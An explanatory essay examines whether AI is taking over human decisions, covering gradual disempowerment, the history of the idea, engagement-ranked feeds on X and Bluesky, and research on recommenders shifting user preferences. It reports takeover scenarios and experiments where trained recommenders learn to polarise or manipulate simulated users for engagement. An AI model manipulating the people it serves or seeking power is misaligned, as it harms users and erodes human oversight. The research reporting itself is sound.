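# Whether AI is already taking over human decisions, and whether this can be prevented or only delayed

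## What counts as AI taking over human decisions

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now make, or help make, many decisions that people once made without them. Software ranks posts in social media feeds, estimates for judges how likely a defendant is to miss a court date, and selects welfare claims for investigation. Chatbots advise people on what to buy and how to answer a landlord, and officials use them to draft policy. In this debate, "AI" covers all of these systems, including statistical formulas with only a few inputs.

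Some writers see this as the early part of a transfer of power. In the strongest form of their argument, the transfer happens without any machine rebelling. Each year people let software settle a few more questions because it is cheaper, faster or better at the job, and each of these choices is sensible on its own. The skills and staff needed to take the decisions back slowly disappear, and anyone who holds out loses ground to those who do not. In the end people still hold office and sign papers, but nothing important depends on what they think. There is never an obvious moment to refuse, because no single step looks like a surrender. On this view, laws and campaigns can slow the process but cannot stop it.

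The argument joins four claims:

1. AI systems already shape or make many decisions.
2. This amounts to control over the people concerned.
3. People hand the decisions over willingly.
4. People can delay the process but cannot prevent it.

Each claim needs its own kind of evidence. Researchers can find out how far AI influences decisions by counting systems and measuring their effects. Whether this influence amounts to control depends partly on what "control" means, which more counting will not settle. Whether people agreed willingly depends on what they knew and what else they could have done at the time. The claim of inevitability is a forecast that relies on technological determinism, the view that technologies and their main social effects follow from physical and economic constraints, whatever people decide.

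The claim that people hand over decisions willingly is also in tension with the claim that this is inevitable. A process that depends on consent should stop when people withhold it, unless something else, such as competition, makes refusal too difficult. One can accept the danger without considering it inevitable. Aguirre (2024), in *Close the Gates to an Inhuman Future*, expects people to "progressively lose control" of AI systems that outperform them, but argues that they can choose not to build such systems.

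### A scale of authority

Software can have more or less say in a decision. Five steps cover most cases.

| Step | Everyday example | What the person keeps |
|---|---|---|
| The system informs | A weather app gives a 70 per cent chance of rain | The whole decision whether to cycle |
| The system ranks the options | An online shop lists 400 kettles, some at the top and most far below | The choice, though few shoppers scroll to the end |
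| The system sets a default | A navigation app starts guiding the driver along one route | The power to pick another route, for a little effort |
| The system decides, subject to veto | A bank's fraud filter blocks a card payment until the customer confirms it by text | The power to reverse the decision, if the customer sees the text |
| The system decides, with no practical way back | A screening program rejects a job application before any recruiter reads it, with no reasons and no appeal | For the applicant, nothing |

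A system's formal role may differ from its role in practice. For example, an official who has to approve or reject two hundred recommendations in an afternoon has a veto under the rules but no time to use it.

The bottom row also depends on whose position one takes. The rejected applicant cannot undo the decision, but the employer could still read the application, change the criteria, or cancel the software. That may well be unjust, but the employer keeps full control of the system, so it is a different problem from humans losing control of machines. Many applicants also had no recourse against employers before there was any software.

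### Three tests

Three questions help to keep such cases apart, and each concerns what people can do in practice as well as what the rules allow:

- Who sets the objective, that is, who chose what the system predicts or maximises, and who can change it?
- Who can override a single decision?
- Who can withdraw the system altogether?

For the fraud filter, the answers are the bank, the customer and the bank. For the screening program, all three answers are the employer.

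*Influence* means that a system changes what people see, think or choose, while people keep the power to change or remove it. Even a feed that swung an election would count as influence if its owners or a legislature could alter the ranking the next day. *Delegation* means that a person or institution lets a system make or shape a decision and keeps, at least formally, the power to take it back. *Takeover* means that AI systems settle consequential matters and people can no longer in practice override, redirect or withdraw them. If a company can still withdraw a system and the public cannot, the company has gained power over the public. This is also a serious problem, but its remedy lies in politics and law, because the company can still be ordered to act.

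An AI takeover of human decisions might be temporary. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) reserves the term *permanent human disempowerment* for a worse outcome, in which humanity loses meaningful influence over the long-term course of civilisation and every realistic means of regaining it, possibly while remaining alive and prosperous. In the sequence the paper describes, authority over consequential decisions passes to AI, human agency erodes, and the loss becomes permanent only when the means of restoration disappear. Each step needs its own evidence. Delegation alone does not establish permanent disempowerment, because people who have delegated may keep decision rights, replacements for the system, and institutions that can revise the arrangement.

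Their analysis makes the point more exact with two quantities. *H*, which runs from 0 to 1, is how much effective influence people have at a given time. *Q* is the probability that people keep or regain meaningful agency, given that some hazardous process is under way. Neither has a calibrated scale; they are shorthand. If a country let software decide all its small civil claims for twenty years, but kept trained judges and a law for switching back, *H* would be low in that field and the local equivalent of *Q* would be high. Evidence that people have little say today is therefore evidence about *H*, and doesn't show that the loss is permanent. A low *Q* wouldn't show that either, since *Q* is estimated before the outcome is known.

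People can lose the ability to regain control well before anyone notices that AI is in charge. In *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*, Kokotajlo (2020) dates takeover to the point of no return, when the people trying to reduce the risk from AI can no longer reduce it much. He thinks this point could come years before superhuman AI arrives. In one of his scenarios, narrow AI systems spread through the economy while commercial and political pressure prevents a change of course.

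In an online discussion of the essay, a critic replied that a point of no return exists only relative to some means of intervening. For example, a falling ball can't be saved once it moves too fast for the net, but a stronger net would allow more time to catch it. The critic also doubted that loss of influence would ever have one identifiable date. Kokotajlo agreed that the point is relative to a particular group and the influence it has now. Anyone who claims that recovery is no longer possible therefore has to say who would attempt it and by what means.

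### Gradual and sudden takeover

Much writing on AI risk concerns a faster event. In an interview recorded in September 2025, Kokotajlo and the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez discussed AI 2027, his narrative forecast in which a race between the United States and China speeds up AI development and ends in takeover by a system whose aims differ from those of its makers. The essay *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* similarly treats a takeover attempt as a choice that is rational from the AI's own perspective and has a realistic chance of success. Such scenarios require a system with goals, plans and a good estimate of its own strength.

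The gradual story requires none of that. People hand over decisions themselves, and the software may be quite unsophisticated. The best-known detailed versions are the gradual disempowerment hypothesis and a scenario by the AI researcher Paul Christiano.

Sienicki and Sienicki keep the two routes apart in their arithmetic. Let *C* be a civilisation-scale catastrophe that AI brings about, and *E* any permanent endpoint, whether extinction, irreversible collapse or disempowerment. Then

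P(*E*) = P(*E* and *C*) + P(*E* and not *C*).

Gradual disempowerment can happen without any catastrophe, so it belongs in the last term, which an analyst who studies only disasters in effect sets to zero. Tests of whether a model schemes or escapes its controls provide evidence about the sudden route. Evidence about the gradual route is more ordinary, such as whether officials ever use their veto or whether an agency could still do the work without AI. The gradual route can also make the sudden one harder to stop, because a society that depends heavily on AI has fewer ways to intervene when a system misbehaves.

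### The idea since 1863

The idea of a gradual takeover is older than the computer. On 13 June 1863, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter by the English writer Samuel Butler, signed "Cellarius". It already contains all four claims: that people were becoming more subservient to machines day by day, that machines would one day hold supremacy over the world, that people acquiesced in their bondage, and that the outcome was "simply a question of time". Butler argued that people keep and improve the machines that serve them best, and that this selection does for machines what natural selection does for plants and animals. He expected people to end up roughly where horses and dogs are now, well fed and well treated.

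Butler then proposed destroying every machine, and said that if this was impossible, our servitude had already begun. This is very good satire, but as an argument it treats any reluctance to give up a useful thing as proof of enslavement. A town that would not give up its water mains can still repair, reroute or replace them. Butler also conceded that the machines of 1863 depended entirely on people to make more of them.

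The discussion turned to government on 28 December 1948, when *Le Monde* published an article by the Dominican friar Dominique Dubarle responding to *Cybernetics*, a new book by the American mathematician Norbert Wiener on control and communication in animals and machines. Triclot (2010) begins *La machine à gouverner*, a history of the idea of a "governing machine", with this article. According to Pièces et main d'œuvre's *Règne machinal*, Dubarle envisaged machines able to administer human societies more efficiently than their members could. By 1980 the worry had become more concrete, and *Le Monde* carried a piece by Louis Kalfon, a graduate of the French school for senior officials, about automated files on the population and the links between them.

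Wiener expected automation to extend to decisions as well as physical work. In a passage that appears in Radical Notes' *The Dilemma of a Scientist in the Age of Cybernetics*, he observed that no labourer can live on a wage low enough to compete with a steam shovel, and predicted that new machines would devalue the brain in the same way, at least for "simpler and more routine decisions". In *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950, revised 1954), he warned against letting a machine decide human conduct unless people had first examined how it acts and knew that its principles were acceptable to them. He pointed out that a machine that learns will not necessarily decide as its owners would have.

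Wiener extended the warning to bureaus, armies and corporations, which he called machines of flesh and blood. This implies that people were losing decisions to impersonal procedures long before AI, which conflicts with much later writing. Anyone who blames AI for the loss has to show what the software adds to the effect of the bureaucracy that uses it.

The most quoted early remark comes from the British mathematician Alan Turing. In a 1951 radio talk, which Aguirre quotes, Turing said that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers" and that people should at some stage expect them to take control. He referred listeners to *Erewhon*, the novel that grew out of Butler's letter. In another broadcast that year, he said that people might keep machines subservient by switching off the power at strategic moments, but should feel greatly humbled even so. Scholars still disagree about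 how much he was joking. He described machines taking control through superior intelligence and did not describe the gradual delegation discussed here.

*Homo Deus* (2016), by the historian Yuval Noah Harari, is probably the most widely read modern account of AI taking over human decisions. Harari argues that authority will pass from human judgement to algorithms as people come to believe that the algorithms know them better than they know themselves. Using a navigation app as his example, he describes software moving from oracle, which answers questions, to agent, which acts on a person's behalf, to sovereign, which shapes what the person wants. The early stages are already familiar to drivers, but the move to sovereign is a prediction.

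### Takeover without agency

Harari's last stage raises the question of whether the term "take over" can apply to software that wants nothing. The answer affects what one counts as evidence.

Kokotajlo started an argument about this on an internet forum for AI risk by describing a world of strong persuasion tools. The software would test propaganda on large populations, choose the news each person reads, or coach a speaker during a conversation. Such tools need neither general intelligence nor goals, but he called the result an AI takeover in his heading. A reader objected that he had instead described either a condition that makes catastrophe more likely or a way for some humans to gain power over others. The reader saw no case for takeover by a system without goals, since it would have no reason to take over.

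Kokotajlo conceded that the heading was a mistake but defended the idea behind it with two stories. In the first, an AI with its own goals persuades people to fill the world with paperclips (a stock example of a worthless aim). It still seems fair to call this an AI takeover, even though humans do all the fighting, managing and research. In the second, the software has no goals. Some people set it, as a joke, to persuade its audience to maximise paperclips, and try it on themselves. It works, and they keep using it to stop their devotion from fading. From the outside, the two worlds look much the same. He found the paperclips unrealistic but expected a milder version, in which believers use such tools to strengthen their own beliefs. He called this a "non-central case" of takeover, though he did not much mind what it was called.

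Another participant doubted that the issue was about AI at all, since some values always spread more easily than others and any change in technology alters which ones do. Kokotajlo accepted this, but thought persuasion tools were a particularly important change, because they make ideologies harder to dislodge and favour those of whoever controls the platforms.

The three tests give an uncomfortable answer for the paperclip enthusiasts. People set the objective and the off switch works, but nobody wants to press it any more. A definition based on ability handles this case badly, but one based on willingness seems worse, because a church or a party newspaper can also leave its followers unwilling to give it up. "Influence" is a better word than "takeover" as long as outsiders, or the same people after changing their minds, could still switch the tool off.

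If an agency has dismissed everyone who knew how to do the work, and no one can rebuild that knowledge, its software may make decisions that nobody can reverse, even if it has no goals. So the reader's broader point, that a system without goals cannot take over, does not follow.

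## How feeds ranked for engagement choose what people see

People who think AI has already begun to take over decisions often cite the social media feed first. A feed is a recommender system, software that selects and orders items such as posts, videos or products for each user. Many large platforms rank their feeds by engagement, measured through activity such as clicks, replies, shares and viewing time. X (formerly Twitter) has published much of the code behind its "For You" feed, so outsiders can study how it works in unusual detail.

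### From a few thousand posts to thirty-five

X (2026) described the main stages in notes that it released with its code in May. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a walk-through by a reader who used AI to trace a fuller release in August, supplies many of the numbers. When someone opens the app, the system does roughly the following:

1. It fetches the user's recent likes, replies and shares, and the list of accounts they follow.
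2. It gathers a few thousand candidate posts. Some are recent posts from accounts the user follows. To find the rest, one neural network turns the user's history into a list of numbers, another does the same for posts from across the platform, and the system picks the posts that match the user most closely.
3. It drops duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen, and anything from an account or with a keyword that the user has blocked or muted.
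4. It predicts how likely this user is to like each remaining post, reply to it, share it, report it and so on. The model is a transformer, the type of neural network behind modern chatbots. X listed fifteen such actions in May, and the August code has about sixty predictions, including how many seconds the user will spend looking.
5. It multiplies each prediction by a weight and adds up the results.
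6. It adjusts the totals. A second post by the same author keeps 62.5 per cent of its score and a third keeps 43.75 per cent. A post from an account the user doesn't follow keeps 75 per cent.
7. It takes the top fifty, removes deleted posts, spam and violent material, and shows thirty-five.

(Anyone who refreshes within three minutes may simply get more from the same batch.)

The platform then logs what the user does. This log feeds into step 1 the next time the app opens, and engineers train later versions of the model on such logs. The log contains reactions only to posts the feed has shown, so if the feed never shows someone gardening posts, the model has little chance of learning that they like gardening. X leaves some room for discovery because its code can move one little-seen post by an author with fewer than 1,000 followers up to around fifteenth place.

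X says it has removed every hand-written feature and most rules of thumb from its feed-ranking system, so the model determines relevance from users' past behaviour. If anger predicts replies, angry posts can rise without an engineer writing a rule that favours them.

Other feeds have used similar ranking methods. In April 2023, Twitter's ranking used predictions of ten types of engagement (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025, *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*). TikTok's ranking used predicted viewing time, likes and comments, according to press reports in 2021.

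### The weighted sum

The calculation in steps 4 and 5 is

score = sum of (weight × predicted probability),

with one term for each action. Suppose a like has a weight of 1 and a reply a weight of 10, and ignore everything else. Post A is a photograph of a neighbour's vegetable patch. The model gives the user a 10 per cent chance of liking it and a 1 per cent chance of replying. Post B says that cyclists should be banned from main roads, and the model predicts a 4 per cent chance of a like and a 5 per cent chance of a reply.

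- Post A: (1 × 0.10) + (10 × 0.01) = 0.20
- Post B: (1 × 0.04) + (10 × 0.05) = 0.54

The feed ranks post B above post A, although the user is less than half as likely to like B. The ranking depends on the weights as much as on the user. With these probabilities, B ranks higher whenever a reply has more than 1.5 times the weight of a like. If the two had equal weight, A would rank higher, with a score of 0.11 to B's 0.09.

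In August 2026, X published the weights its feed-ranking algorithm uses. Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms* describes the release, quoting a TechCrunch report. Social Media Today lists the main figures from a Business Insider reporter's reading of the code.

| Predicted action | Approximate weight |
|---|---|
| Copying the post's link | 20 |
| Replying, quoting, or sharing by direct message | 5 |
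| Following the author | 4 |
| Reposting | 1 |
| Liking | 0.5 |
| Blocking the author | −31 |
| Tapping "not interested" | −43 |
| Muting the author | −59 |
| Reporting the post | −234 |

A reply has ten times the weight of a like here too, so before any adjustments post A would score 0.10 and post B 0.27. The negative weights can reverse that order. If the model also predicted a one in a thousand chance that the user would report post B, B's score would fall by 0.234 to about 0.04, below A's.

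*A Like Is Worth 0.5* explains that the weights in X's code multiply predictions of what one viewer will do, not counts of what other people have already done. Some readers of the code were therefore wrong to divide 234 by 0.5 and conclude that one report cancels 468 likes. The weights also make up for how rare some actions are. People report posts so seldom that the prediction would hardly affect the score without a very large multiplier. For the same reason, a weight of 5 for replies doesn't show that X considers a reply ten times as valuable as a like.

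### Why behaviour is a poor guide to wishes

A feed ranked for engagement treats what people do as evidence of what they want. Economists call preferences inferred from behaviour *revealed preferences*, and those people report when asked *stated preferences*. Milli and colleagues observe that economists have usually trusted revealed preferences more, because survey answers can predict behaviour poorly and people may say what they think the researcher hopes to hear.

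Engagement is an unreliable measure of what users want, though. The log looks the same whether a user replies to post B because they enjoy arguing about cyclists, or replies in anger and wishes an hour later that they had never seen the post.

Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan built a mathematical model of a platform whose users have both impulsive and reflective preferences. Impulse can keep users scrolling when on reflection they would rather stop. The platform is run to make its users happy, but it can observe only their engagement. If someone scrolls for ninety minutes at night, their engagement doesn't show whether the posts were worth the time or just hard to stop reading. In the model, a rise in engagement may leave users better or worse off, depending on what kind of content caused it. Even a company with no interest in profit could therefore make its users less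 happy by giving them what they click on.

*Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, an experiment from 2023, provides similar evidence. It compared recommendations based on what people actually wanted with recommendations based on what they ideally wanted. People were more likely to choose the first kind and enjoyed it more, but they were less likely to think their time well spent and less willing to pay for the service or use it again. Their enjoyment makes it harder to claim that what people want on reflection is always what they truly want. Someone who enjoys a sensational article and disapproves of it afterwards has two preferences, and it isn't obvious which one a feed should serve.

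*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) makes a more general argument about what a score leaves out. It models a person who cares about several attributes of the world and a machine whose objective includes only some of them. The attributes compete for limited resources. In the paper's example, the designers of a recommender care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content, and the well-being of the community, and the true value is the sum of all four. Because users' attention is finite, the squares of the four numbers can add up to no more than 100. The designers include revenue and engagement quality in the objective but leave out diversity and well-being. Well-being is by far the hardest of the four to measure.

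In an invented example, revenue and engagement quality start at 1 each, and diversity and well-being at 7 each. The squares add up to 100 and the true value is 16. As the machine pushes up the two attributes in its objective, the other two have to fall. When all four reach 5, the true value has risen to 20, the best possible outcome. The machine continues because its own objective can still improve. It finishes with the two attributes in its objective at about 7.1 each and the other two at zero (taking zero as the minimum), and the true value has fallen to about 14.1. Anyone who checked only the first half of the run would have seen the true value rising and concluded that more optimisation was better.

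The paper's first theorem is that if the process settles at some point, every omitted attribute ends at its minimum. The second gives the condition under which this is certain to harm the person, which is roughly that no attribute can rise or fall without limit while the person's utility stays the same. Then, if even one omitted attribute can fall far enough, the machine will eventually push the person's utility below any given level.

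The result assumes that the objective never changes, that the machine pursues it to the limit, and that improving one attribute eventually means giving up some of another. These are strong assumptions, and actual feeds are less extreme. Users leave if a feed becomes bad enough, and the weights for blocking and reporting capture some of what the other signals miss. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that, in theory, the person can end up better off by updating the objective at regular intervals as conditions change. Their theorem gives reason to expect trouble from a fixed and incomplete score, but researchers have to measure how far a particular feed has drifted from what its users want.

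### Measurements on Twitter, X and Bluesky

For two weeks in February 2023, Milli and colleagues audited Twitter with 806 users in the United States. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets the ranking algorithm would have shown each person, hiding them during collection. The researchers also fetched the ten most recent tweets from the accounts that person followed. Participants then rated both sets, mixed in random order, and said whether they wanted to see tweets like each one.

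This last question makes the study useful. A separate audit from around the same time found more emotion in Twitter's ranked feed than in a chronological one. But people may prefer the more emotional posts by the accounts they follow, in which case the algorithm is finding what they would have picked themselves. To rule this out, researchers have to ask people which posts they want to see.

Milli and colleagues reported effect sizes in the 2023 preprint of their paper, in standard deviations of the tweets in the chronological feed. The tweets chosen by the algorithm expressed more anger (0.47), were more partisan (0.24) and showed more hostility to the other political side (0.24). Readers felt worse about their political opponents after reading them (by 0.17) and slightly better about their own side (0.08). They also reported more happiness, anger, sadness and anxiety, although the researchers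 had expected the ranked feed to leave people happier and less angry because companies test their algorithms for whether users come back.

Overall, participants slightly preferred the algorithm's selection of tweets, but they did not prefer the political tweets it chose. The researchers also built a third feed from the tweets that people said they most wanted, and it contained less anger and hostility. It may also have contained more posts that agreed with the reader's own views, which some people would think outweighs the benefit. The participants were volunteers from an online work platform and rated only the top of their feeds, so the exact figures might not hold for everyone on Twitter, let alone on X three years later.

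A second study, *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026), compared people's values with those expressed in their feeds. The researchers recruited 715 users of X, chosen to match the American population, in September and October 2024. Participants completed a standard questionnaire on 19 basic values, such as caring, tradition and security. A language model labelled the values expressed in posts from the accounts they followed, and the researchers looked at which of these posts the For You feed promoted. They then compared each person's ranking of the values with the ranking in the posts, on a scale from −1 (reverse order) through 0 (no relation) to 1 (same order).

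The posts available from accounts people followed matched their values moderately well (0.30), but the feed's choices among those posts went slightly against those values (−0.15). The mismatch was larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a replication the figure for Republicans was slightly positive. Participants noticed some of this partisan difference but overestimated how well the feed fitted their values.

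The researchers suspect that replies lead X's algorithm to show Democrats posts that conflict with their values. People tended to like and repost things that fitted their values, with correlations between 0.22 and 0.41, but for replies the correlation was only 0.06 among Republicans and −0.07 among Democrats. Replies made up just 6.8 per cent of engagement, but Twitter's 2023 code gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. If Democrats often reply to posts they object to, the algorithm will show them more such posts to reply to.

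This explanation fits the data, but Epstein and colleagues say that nobody has yet tested it causally. The evidence on individual behaviour is also thin, coming from 961 labelled likes, reposts and replies by 149 people. If 6.8 per cent of those were replies, there were only about 65 replies. Epstein said in 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) that X might simply have more right-wing content. A person's values also differ from what they want to read, since someone who cares little for tradition may still want to know what traditionalists are doing. The Twitter audit avoided this problem by asking about the tweets themselves.

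Some of the publicity overstated the findings. Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), a news item from the institute that helped fund the work, told readers that users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with. The figures for likes and reposts show the opposite. The paper found a problem with one fairly rare kind of engagement that had a very large weight.

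Both of these studies observed a company's algorithm from outside. A team led by William Brady of Northwestern University was able to build its own, because the social network Bluesky lets outsiders run custom feeds. Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* describes the experiment, which appeared in *Nature*. It involved 2,000 American Bluesky users over the eight weeks around the 2024 presidential election. The researchers assigned each person at random to one of three feeds:

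- an engagement feed, built to resemble those on X and Meta's platforms;
- a chronological feed;
- a "diversified extremity" feed, which ranked very frequent posters lower, made toxic posts less likely to appear and constructive ones more likely.

The engagement feed showed about 37 per cent more moral outrage and political content than the chronological feed before the election, and nearly 80 per cent more after it. Its users came to see their network as more hostile to the other party, and they underestimated how inappropriate other people found toxic posts. But their posting, liking and sharing did not differ significantly from that of the other groups. On this evidence, the ranking changed what people saw and what they believed about one another much more than what they did. How far feeds change people's own opinions is a separate question.

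The diversified feed reduced toxic content, as the team designed it to. After the election, its users also reported enjoying Bluesky more than users of the engagement feed did. This is stronger causal evidence than the audit of X offers, because the team assigned users to feeds at random. However, the evidence is limited because Bluesky's users lean left and the experiment lasted only two months.

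### Who can change the objective

People at the company set a feed's objective and can change it, as X did in the summer of 2026. Nikita Bier, until recently X's head of product, said in response to the study of X that the feed no longer favoured replies in the old way. In a statement quoted by 404 Media, he said that "the largest contributor of seeing ragebait was the reply predictor" and that the company had been aware of it. He said that in July X gave predicted replies a fifteenfold boost on posts by friends, and that this cut ragebait by an order of magnitude.

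The published code is a little different. According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, X adds 15 to the usual reply weight of 5 when two people follow each other and the post is original, for a total of 20, or four times the usual weight. This still changes the outcome of the earlier example if Post A, about the vegetable patch, comes from a friend who follows the user back and Post B, the remark about cyclists, comes from a stranger. Post A now scores (0.5 × 0.10) + (20 × 0.01) = 0.25. Post B scores 0.27, which the discount for strangers reduces to 0.20. The user's habits are the same, but Post A now ranks higher because someone at X changed a number.

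Bier's estimate of the effect is the company's own, and outsiders can't easily check it. Several Slashdot commenters objected more broadly that nobody outside X can confirm that it runs the code it published. This is a good reason to distrust the company's account. The objection is also about X's secrecy, and an inspector with access to its servers could check which code it runs.

Users can override individual choices to a limited extent by scrolling past a post, muting its author, tapping "not interested", or switching to the chronological feed. The negative weights in the table suggest that some of these actions matter a good deal. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* likewise concluded from the weights Twitter published in 2023 that users could improve their feeds by spending a little time on negative feedback. But Milli and colleagues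 cite studies in which people with such controls still struggled to get recommendations that matched their stated wishes. Users also can't object to what the feed leaves out, because it shows them thirty-five posts out of a few thousand and doesn't list the rest.

X could withdraw the For You feed tomorrow and show a chronological one instead, and a legislature could order it to. A single user can leave, but the feed will still shape what other users see.

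These answers make the feed a case of influence, and a company holds the power behind it. The feed can show Democrats posts that annoy them without anyone at X having decided that it should. The pattern may have emerged from the weight given to replies and a great deal of data, in which case the software did something its owners hadn't chosen. But once they knew about it, they could decide whether to keep it. The situation would be different if the owners wanted to change the ranking and could not.

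### Market pressure on the companies

Defenders of the takeover claim reply that a company can change the weights in principle, but competition limits what it can do in practice. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Better Feeds* (2025) explains that platforms funded by advertising earn more when people click, share and watch more in the short term. The platforms reward product teams for short-term gains in use, and investors reward the companies for them. A firm that makes its feed calmer may lose its users' time to a rival that does not.

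There is good evidence that ranking feeds for engagement holds users' attention, which is what advertisers pay for. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned active American users of X to a ranked or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Moving people from the chronological feed to the ranked one increased their engagement and shifted some of their political opinions. Twitter's own randomised tests had earlier found that the ranked feed kept people on the platform for longer. A company that went back to chronological order would probably lose advertising revenue.

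Platforms may lose much less from other changes to the feed than from switching to chronological order. Milli and colleagues report on a workshop of 18 experts from seven large platforms, who agreed that many platforms already use survey questions such as "How interested are you in this post?" in their ranking, and that this can improve user retention. The obstacle they describe is partly technical, because people answer surveys far less often than they click, which leaves less data to learn from. The 2023 experiment on ideal preferences also suggests that a feed people approve of could be easier to charge for.

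None of this shows that the calmer feeds would make as much money. The Bluesky team measured enjoyment, but a company would want to see several years of advertising revenue. Still, the pressure to rank for engagement comes from advertisers, investors and rival firms, who all respond to prices and rules. A rule that applied to every platform at once would remove much of the penalty for being the first to change.

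## How far feeds change what people think and want

A feed that annoys someone for an evening has influenced them, but it may not have changed their opinions or tastes. Some supporters of the takeover claim argue that recommender systems gradually change users until they want whatever the software is good at supplying. A change in a user's preferences caused by what a recommender system showed them is an *induced preference shift*. Computer scientists have worked out why a system might gain from such shifts, mostly by studying simulated users. Social scientists have randomly changed the feeds of thousands of real users and then asked about their opinions.

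### Why a system might gain from changing its users

If a company judges its recommender by how well it predicts clicks, the score can rise because the predictions have improved or because the users have become easier to predict. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) uses the term "auto-induced distributional shift" for cases where an algorithm's own behaviour changes the data it later receives. A news site's recommender can cause such a shift by changing readers' interests or by driving away readers who are hard to predict. The effect isn't always bad, since a good collision alarm also changes its later data by preventing many of the crashes it predicts.

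Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) express the idea mathematically in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*. A user's preferences at step *t* are a list of numbers, *u*, and each item of content is a list of the same length, *x*. Multiplying the lists entry by entry and adding up the results gives the item's value to the user. Someone with a preference of 0.9 for football and 0.1 for opera gets 0.9 from a video that is entirely about football and 0.1 from one that is entirely about opera. The system shows a selection and observes what the user picks, but it never observes the user's preferences. The user's internal state then changes, depending on what it was before and what the system showed.

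Whether this movement matters to the system depends on how far ahead it looks. Suppose a video app will make ten recommendations to a football fan. Football videos yield 0.5 units of engagement at every step, or 5.0 in total. Videos about betting yield only 0.3 for the first two steps. By then the user's tastes have moved, and the betting videos yield 0.8 at each of the remaining eight steps:

(2 × 0.3) + (8 × 0.8) = 7.0

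A system that maximises the chance of the next click shows football, because the user's click probability is 0.5 for football and 0.3 for betting. It makes the same choice at every later step. A system that maximises engagement over all ten steps shows betting. Over three steps football still leads, by 1.5 expected clicks to 1.4, but over four steps betting leads by 2.2 to 2.0. If the user's tastes never changed, ten betting videos would yield only 3.0 expected clicks, fewer than ten football videos, so the long-horizon system gains from showing betting only because tastes change. The next-click system might also change the user's tastes, since ten football videos in a row could make anyone keener on football or tired of it, but it doesn't take that effect into account when choosing a video.

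These totals don't measure whether the change was good for the user. They would be the same if the example used opera instead of betting. Carroll and colleagues observe that standard engagement measures ignore preference change, so a system that completely overwrote someone's preferences would still score well if the person stayed engaged.

Engineers often build long-horizon systems with reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward over time. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, a co-author of Carroll's, warned about this combination in *Human Compatible* (2019). *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) summarises his concern that such a system might learn to choose posts partly for their long-term influence on the user, and so alter the user's interests and beliefs. For this to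 happen, some posts must change users in a way that raises later engagement, and the training process must pick up the connection, but the software needs no ill will or understanding of people.

### Experiments on simulated users

Kasirzadeh and Evans tested whether training would teach a recommender program to make users more partisan in order to get more clicks. Their program makes thirty recommendations to a simulated user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. The five simulated users have different clicking habits. The "strong left" user, for example, starts with a 40 per cent chance of clicking a left-wing post and a 10 per cent chance of clicking each of the other kinds. The researchers also programmed partisan users to become more partisan when shown posts from the opposing side, which raises their chance of clicking posts from their own side to a maximum of 75 per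 cent.

The trained system spent most of the first quarter of the session finding out what left-wing users liked. In the second quarter it showed them mainly right-wing posts, which they seldom clicked. In the second half it showed them mainly left-wing posts, and by then they had become more left-wing. It did the same with right-wing users, with the two kinds of post swapped. It could not polarise the centrist user, so it recommended what that user already preferred.

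The polarising strategy earned little more than a crude alternative, which picked sources at random for the first third of the session and then stuck with whichever had done best. Yet when the researchers repeated the training, the system kept arriving at the polarising strategy. They based their rule about opposing posts on studies of social media users, but simplified it a great deal. So the result is good evidence that a learner can find and exploit such a weakness where one exists, but we can infer very little from it about how common the weakness is among people.

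Krueger and colleagues showed that training recommenders only for the next click, an obvious remedy, may not be enough to stop them from learning to change their users. They distinguish between an incentive being *present*, meaning that changing users would increase the learner's reward, and the training method *revealing* that incentive to the learner. Next-click training usually keeps the incentive hidden. To test whether a training method does so, they built a small game in which a learner gains half a point by defecting but loses a full point in the next round. A learner trained to maximize only its present-round score should always defect, scoring −0.5 per round, although always cooperating would score 0.

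In the game, ordinary next-click learners did defect. The researchers then added an outer loop, which trains many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. Many learners now cooperated, giving up points in the current round to gain more in later rounds, although the rewards had not changed. In a toy news service with simulated readers, the same outer loop improved the predictions but also made the readers' interests shift sooner and further. Moving the learners between copies of the environment, so that none could benefit from its own earlier actions, mostly solved the problem in the game but did not work well in the news service.

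To try to measure the harm done when feeds change what users want, Carroll and colleagues trained several recommenders on simulated users. They scored the users' choices twice, first by the users' preferences at the time and then by their original preferences.

| Recommender | Score by current preferences | Score by initial preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Next-click | 5.71 | 1.99 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 |
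| Long-horizon, with a penalty for shifting preferences | 5.28 | 6.21 |

The long-horizon system got 31 per cent more engagement than the next-click system, but its users were choosing things that had no value to them by their original tastes. The next-click system also changed users' preferences, though less. Adding the penalty largely fixed the problem and reduced engagement by about 30 per cent compared with the unpenalised long-horizon system.

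Any such penalty depends on a judgment about which changes are acceptable. People change their minds without help from software, and a feed that kept their tastes fixed would serve them poorly. Carroll and colleagues therefore also compare how users change under the system with how they would have changed if it had shown them random content. They treat random content as a rough stand-in for having no recommender, and accept that the comparison will sometimes flag harmless changes.

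In the paper's simulation, some preferences made users' choices more predictable, so a system optimizing for the long term could do better by manipulating users toward those preferences. The paper warns that not all real settings will have this property.

### Evidence from deployed systems

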